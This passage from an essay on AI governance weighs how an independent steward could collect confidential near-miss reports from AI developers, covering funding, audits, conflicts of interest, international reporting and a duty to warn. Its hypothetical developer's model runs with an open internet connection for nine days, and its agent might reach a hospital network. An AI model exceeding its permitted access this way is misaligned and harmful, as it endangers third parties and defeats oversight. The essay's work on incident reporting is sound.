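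The levy is probably the best main source of funding for an AI steward, along with a reserve large enough to cover a year's work. Until Congress passes a levy, developers could make a similar arrangement by contract. If each developer put five years' dues, about $8.3 million, into an account it could not draw on, none could threaten to withhold its money until renewal approached.

### Appointments, staff and audits

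Secure funding does not make an institution candid. The NRC collects compulsory fees, yet the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) argued that many NRC employees did not trust their managers enough to raise problems freely. A steward needs protection for the people who run it as well as secure funding.

INPO's training programme is a better model for appointments than its main board. Five people decide whether to renew a utility's accreditation, and three of them must come from outside the utilities, Place told Gallier. INPO also has an advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, but it can only advise. An AI steward could require that most members of its board, and of any panel that settles a disputed notice, have no financial ties to developers. Several institutions should choose the members, so that no developer or government picks most of them. Limiting directors to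 a single six-year term would also help, since directors who can't be reappointed have less reason to please the people who chose them.

INPO's system of loaned staff would be a bad fit because an analyst on loan from Alder would read its rivals' reports and then go back to Alder. The steward should hire its own analysts, make them sell their shares in AI developers, and keep them away from files about a former employer for at least two years.

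The steward should also delay its analysts' moves to developers, but California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job. The steward could instead keep departing analysts on its payroll for a year without access to reports. If two analysts left each year, at $250,000 each, this would cost $500,000, or 5% of the $10 million budget.

The prospect of an industry job does not always make officials lenient. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined firms that defend companies had tended to get tougher results, perhaps to advertise their skill. A steward's analyst could not advertise this way, because the work is confidential. A developer considering the analyst for a job would mostly remember whether the analyst had been easy to deal with.

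Published audits could catch some of the remaining problems. The steward would record every request to change or delay a notice, along with who made it and what happened next. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest, and a steward's charter could serve the same purpose. If the charter required a warning to everyone at risk within three days, an auditor could count the late warnings and check how many followed a request from a payer. That would provide most of the evidence needed for Carpenter and Moss's test.

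The auditor would not find a shared outlook in the record of requests, because nobody at Alder asked the analyst to treat the open connection as a minor slip. To check for one, the auditor could ask vetted investigators from aviation or medicine to judge how serious each event was in a sample of the original reports, then compare their judgments with the steward's published notices.

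## Whether rival firms and the public can trust the same steward

Developers want as few people as possible to read their reports, and nobody from a competitor. The public can't read the reports, so it needs some other proof that the steward isn't hiding a danger. An auditor who compares the original reports with the steward's notices would reassure the public, but Alder would see the auditor as one more person who knows its secrets.

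### What rivals could learn

A near-miss report can reveal how a developer works. To explain what its model was doing in the test environment for nine days, Alder might have to describe how it trained the model, what tools the model had and how staff monitored it. Everyone would benefit if a competitor copied the monitoring, but the competitor could also copy the training methods.

A competitor can also use a report to decide whom to hire. If Alder reports that one small team found a fault everyone else had missed, a rival could offer that team more money. The steward can remove the names, but the profession is so small that many people already know who runs Alder's tests.

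Alder would also worry about being the only developer to report. Suppose the steward gives its detailed analysis only to contributors, Alder values it at $300,000 for each other developer that contributes, and Alder loses $1 million if a rival identifies it as the source of a report. If only one other developer contributes, Alder gains $300,000 but stands to lose $1 million, because that developer knows that every report it didn't send came from Alder. If two others contribute, Alder gains $600,000, and a guess by either has an even chance of being right, for an expected cost of $500,000. If all five others contribute, Alder gains $1.5 million and the expected cost of a guess falls to $200,000.

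With these invented figures, Alder should join if it expects at least two others to join, and otherwise stay out. The other developers face the same choice, so all six might stay out even though each would gain if they all joined. A contract that took effect only when four developers had signed would remove the risk of going first.

Anthropic seems to think this way about other safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's share-offering documents that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry slows down too.

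### Investors, suppliers and competitors

Developers' financial ties make it hard to find a neutral company. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Their shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners".

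Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The prospectus also warns that cloud providers may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete with it.

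OpenAI and Anthropic share some backers. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut a separate promise of financial support for OpenAI from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Nvidia and Microsoft have also committed $10 billion and $5 billion, respectively, to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to The State of AI.

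These arrangements are common in the industry. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms, in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. By value, 46.4% of investment between AI firms was between firms that also did business with each other. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted the full value of a funding round even if an AI firm supplied only part of it.

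Requiring members with a conflict of interest to stand aside would not make the Frontier Model Forum neutral. If Anthropic reported a near miss, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have to withdraw, leaving two competitors, Meta and OpenAI, to decide what to publish. If OpenAI reported one, Anthropic, Google and Meta would decide.

Nvidia may well be neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI, since it sells chips to both and has invested in both. It is less neutral between developers and the public. If a notice persuaded every developer to run fewer agents until they had fixed a fault, Nvidia could lose sales, whichever developer had reported it. Nvidia gave up formal control of the alliance behind SAFE by handing it to the Linux Foundation, but it still has a financial interest in how many agents developers run.

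Because Anthropic's shares are listed, news of a serious near miss could move their price, and someone who learned of one in confidence and traded on it could be breaking insider-trading law. The steward would have to restrict trading by everyone who saw identifiable reports, including outside reviewers. It would also have to choose its storage carefully, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest cloud providers, and renting from one of them could put Alder's report on a competitor's computers.

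### Reports from China and Europe

A steward made up of American companies or agencies would struggle to get reports from Chinese developers, partly because of Chinese law. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

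Later that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended the business from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not reporting the flaw to the ministry promptly. A Chinese developer that found a fault in a foreign vendor's test environment would have to consider that case before contacting an American steward.

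Leaving out Chinese developers would create a large gap in the reports. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that businesses are using open models, mostly from China, for important decisions. Users could report some of the near misses themselves, though not those that occur during training. Matias and Zhang note that developers have trouble observing incidents involving open models, which run on other people's computers, so users would often know more about them than developers would.

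European developers have fewer reasons to stay away. France's Mistral has joined the alliance behind SAFE, although working on shared software is much less sensitive than reporting its own failures. But if Mistral were the only developer near the frontier in a purely European steward, most readers would assume that any notice about training a near-frontier model concerned Mistral.

Since the late 1980s, confidential aviation reporting systems from different countries have compared lessons through the International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group. Its members include NASA's system, Britain's CHIRP and a Chinese system, and each keeps its own reports. AI stewards could likewise publish joint notices without identifying the country where an event happened. However, AI reports might contain strategic secrets, unlike a report about a confusing runway sign, so the US and Chinese governments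 would probably both want to vet what an AI steward sent abroad.

### Whom the public trusts

No pollster seems to have asked who should hold confidential reports of AI incidents. The closest questions are about who should test AI, govern it or set its safety standards. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey from 2025. Fathom (2025), a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI, asked about trust. Two more polls date from June 2026, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). AIPI favours stronger safety rules.

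| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | US adults | Who should test and evaluate AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fathom | Americans | Whom they trust to govern AI | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies or government should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
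| Verasight | 1,690 US adults | Whom they trust more "to determine whether the model is safe" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

Independent experts came first in both polls that offered them as an answer. Government ranked above companies in three of the four polls and below them in Fathom's. The wording may explain some of the difference. AIPI described company-led standards as companies evaluating themselves, which probably put people off. Verasight asked its question while Anthropic and the government were in dispute over a new model, so some answers may reflect opinions about that dispute.

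Trust in government also depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge the model, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. A steward inside government could gain and lose supporters with each change of president.

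Universities do fairly well in surveys of public trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on AI, found that university researchers were among the people Americans trusted most for guidance on AI safety, although one in five trusted nobody. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), schools and universities scored −3, AI companies −14 and the federal government −28. Each score is the share of people who trusted the institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who distrusted it, so it doesn't measure trust in the institution to keep developers' secrets.

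The polls weakly favour a university or charity over an association of developers. None of the published questions covers whether people would still trust independent experts if developers paid them. When Just Capital, a non-profit that studies companies' behaviour, asked who should monitor AI safety, the most popular answer, a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, got only 23%.

Keeping the reports secret could be harder to defend than the choice of any particular steward. In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Near-miss reports are more sensitive than test results, but people who want test results published may not trust an archive of near misses that they can't see.

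### A pilot's criticism of SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official with a pilot's licence, made this argument about SAFE in *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, August 2026). Accascina recalls mistakenly flying into the corner of controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay clear. Accascina reported the mistake to NASA, a public agency that does not regulate pilots and has no commercial interest in their mistakes. SAFE has no such body; its participating organisations would run it, and governments could only observe.

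Accascina accepts that industry can build such a system faster than governments can, but warns that the founders may settle what counts as an incident before anyone else can influence it. Accascina compares this with the internet's system of names and addresses, which passed to private-sector management after 1998. The American government's special role in that system was not settled until 2016. Accascina therefore wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help design SAFE's categories and spread its lessons from the start, without being able to veto findings or read confidential reports.

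NASA's example supports a non-commercial steward more than an international one. NASA is an agency of one government, and a Chinese developer would trust it no more than it would trust NIST. CHIRP shows that a non-commercial steward need not be a public body. Under Accascina's disclosure rule, which would suit any of the candidates, reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with "exceptions narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

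A reader, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out in the comments that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not its pilot reports it, but nobody outside an AI company can observe its systems in the same way. Flores also doubted that legislators would offer AI companies the limited immunity that encourages pilots to report. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

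That reply doesn't answer the objection, because a common record could still leave out the worst cases and reassure people who didn't know those cases were missing. But Flores slightly overstates the difference. Radar can show that a pilot was in the wrong place but not that the pilot misheard an instruction, which is why NASA also needs reports. And outsiders do see some AI failures, as Hugging Face did, though seldom near misses.

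Outside evaluators could give the public a more independent way to check whether companies report their near misses. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees and said the evaluators could publish findings without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An evaluator who found the open connection in Alder's records could check whether Alder had told the steward. But the public would have to trust the evaluators too, and Nguyen warns that AI companies have often paid the same evaluators for other work and hired away their staff.

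### Public members, deadlines and audits

The most obvious remedy for secrecy is to add public members to the steward's board, but they could do little if they saw only what the staff chose to show them. Developers would resist giving them the original reports, especially if some of the members were campaigners or former regulators. A compromise would let the public members choose an outside auditor and read all its findings, but not the original reports. They should also be free to publish a dissent if they think the steward has played down a danger.

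A deadline would prevent the steward from putting off an embarrassing lesson indefinitely. But if it published every lesson exactly 90 days after receiving the report, readers could work out when the report arrived and look for a developer that had stopped a test that week. Publishing lessons in quarterly batches, with none held for more than six months, would make the developer harder to identify. The auditor could approve an extension, which would lapse after another three months unless the steward justified it again.

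Developers' lawyers would resist even the looser deadline. A plaintiff's lawyer who read a lesson about test environments that open to the internet partway through a test would know what to ask all six developers. The steward can't remove this risk without making the lesson useless, so some developers would join only if a law protected their reports.

Rivals would probably accept an outside audit more readily, because a vetted auditor can inspect the files without publishing them. The auditor should look mainly at what the steward withheld. If the steward withheld 200 findings in a year, ten of them without good reason, a random sample of 30 would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one was withheld without good reason, the same sample would have just a 15% chance of including it. That one finding could be the most dangerous of the year, so the auditor should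 read every finding that the original report suggests is serious and sample only the rest.

The auditor could then publish how many findings the steward had withheld and why, so the public would learn more than it does from the Forum's closed record. Developers would object if the auditor broke the totals down by company, because the company that reported most candidly would look the most dangerous.

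The steward's analysts should also be able to take concerns to the auditor without risking their jobs. In the AIPI poll, 69% of voters supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks to the government, and 14% opposed it.

### The duty to warn

None of these remedies works quickly enough if a report shows that people are in immediate danger. American courts have faced this conflict between confidentiality and safety in psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's supreme court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins" and ruled that therapists must take reasonable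 care to protect a patient's intended victim.

Telling the authorities had not been enough to protect Tarasoff. An AI steward should likewise warn the people at risk directly.

But a duty to warn can also make people say less. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn for therapists had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of state laws can't settle the question, and AI companies may not respond as psychiatric patients do. Still, the finding is a good reason to define the duty narrowly and explain it to developers before they report anything.

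The duty to warn could apply when a report shows that serious harm is likely within days and the people at risk do not know. The steward would give the developer a few hours to warn them, and if it had not, would warn them without its consent. The warning would describe the fault and how to guard against it, without naming the source. NASA already sends de-identified alerts when a pilot reports a hazard that someone should fix. Sometimes no wording could protect the source for long. If Alder's own agent had got into a hospital's network, the steward should warn the hospital even if everyone could then identify Alder.

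Developers would probably resist this duty more than any other remedy. They could not control when a warning went out, and rivals could still connect it to a recent test or a sudden change at the company. But if all six developers were equally likely to be the source of a fault that threatened the others, each would receive five warnings for every one its own report caused.
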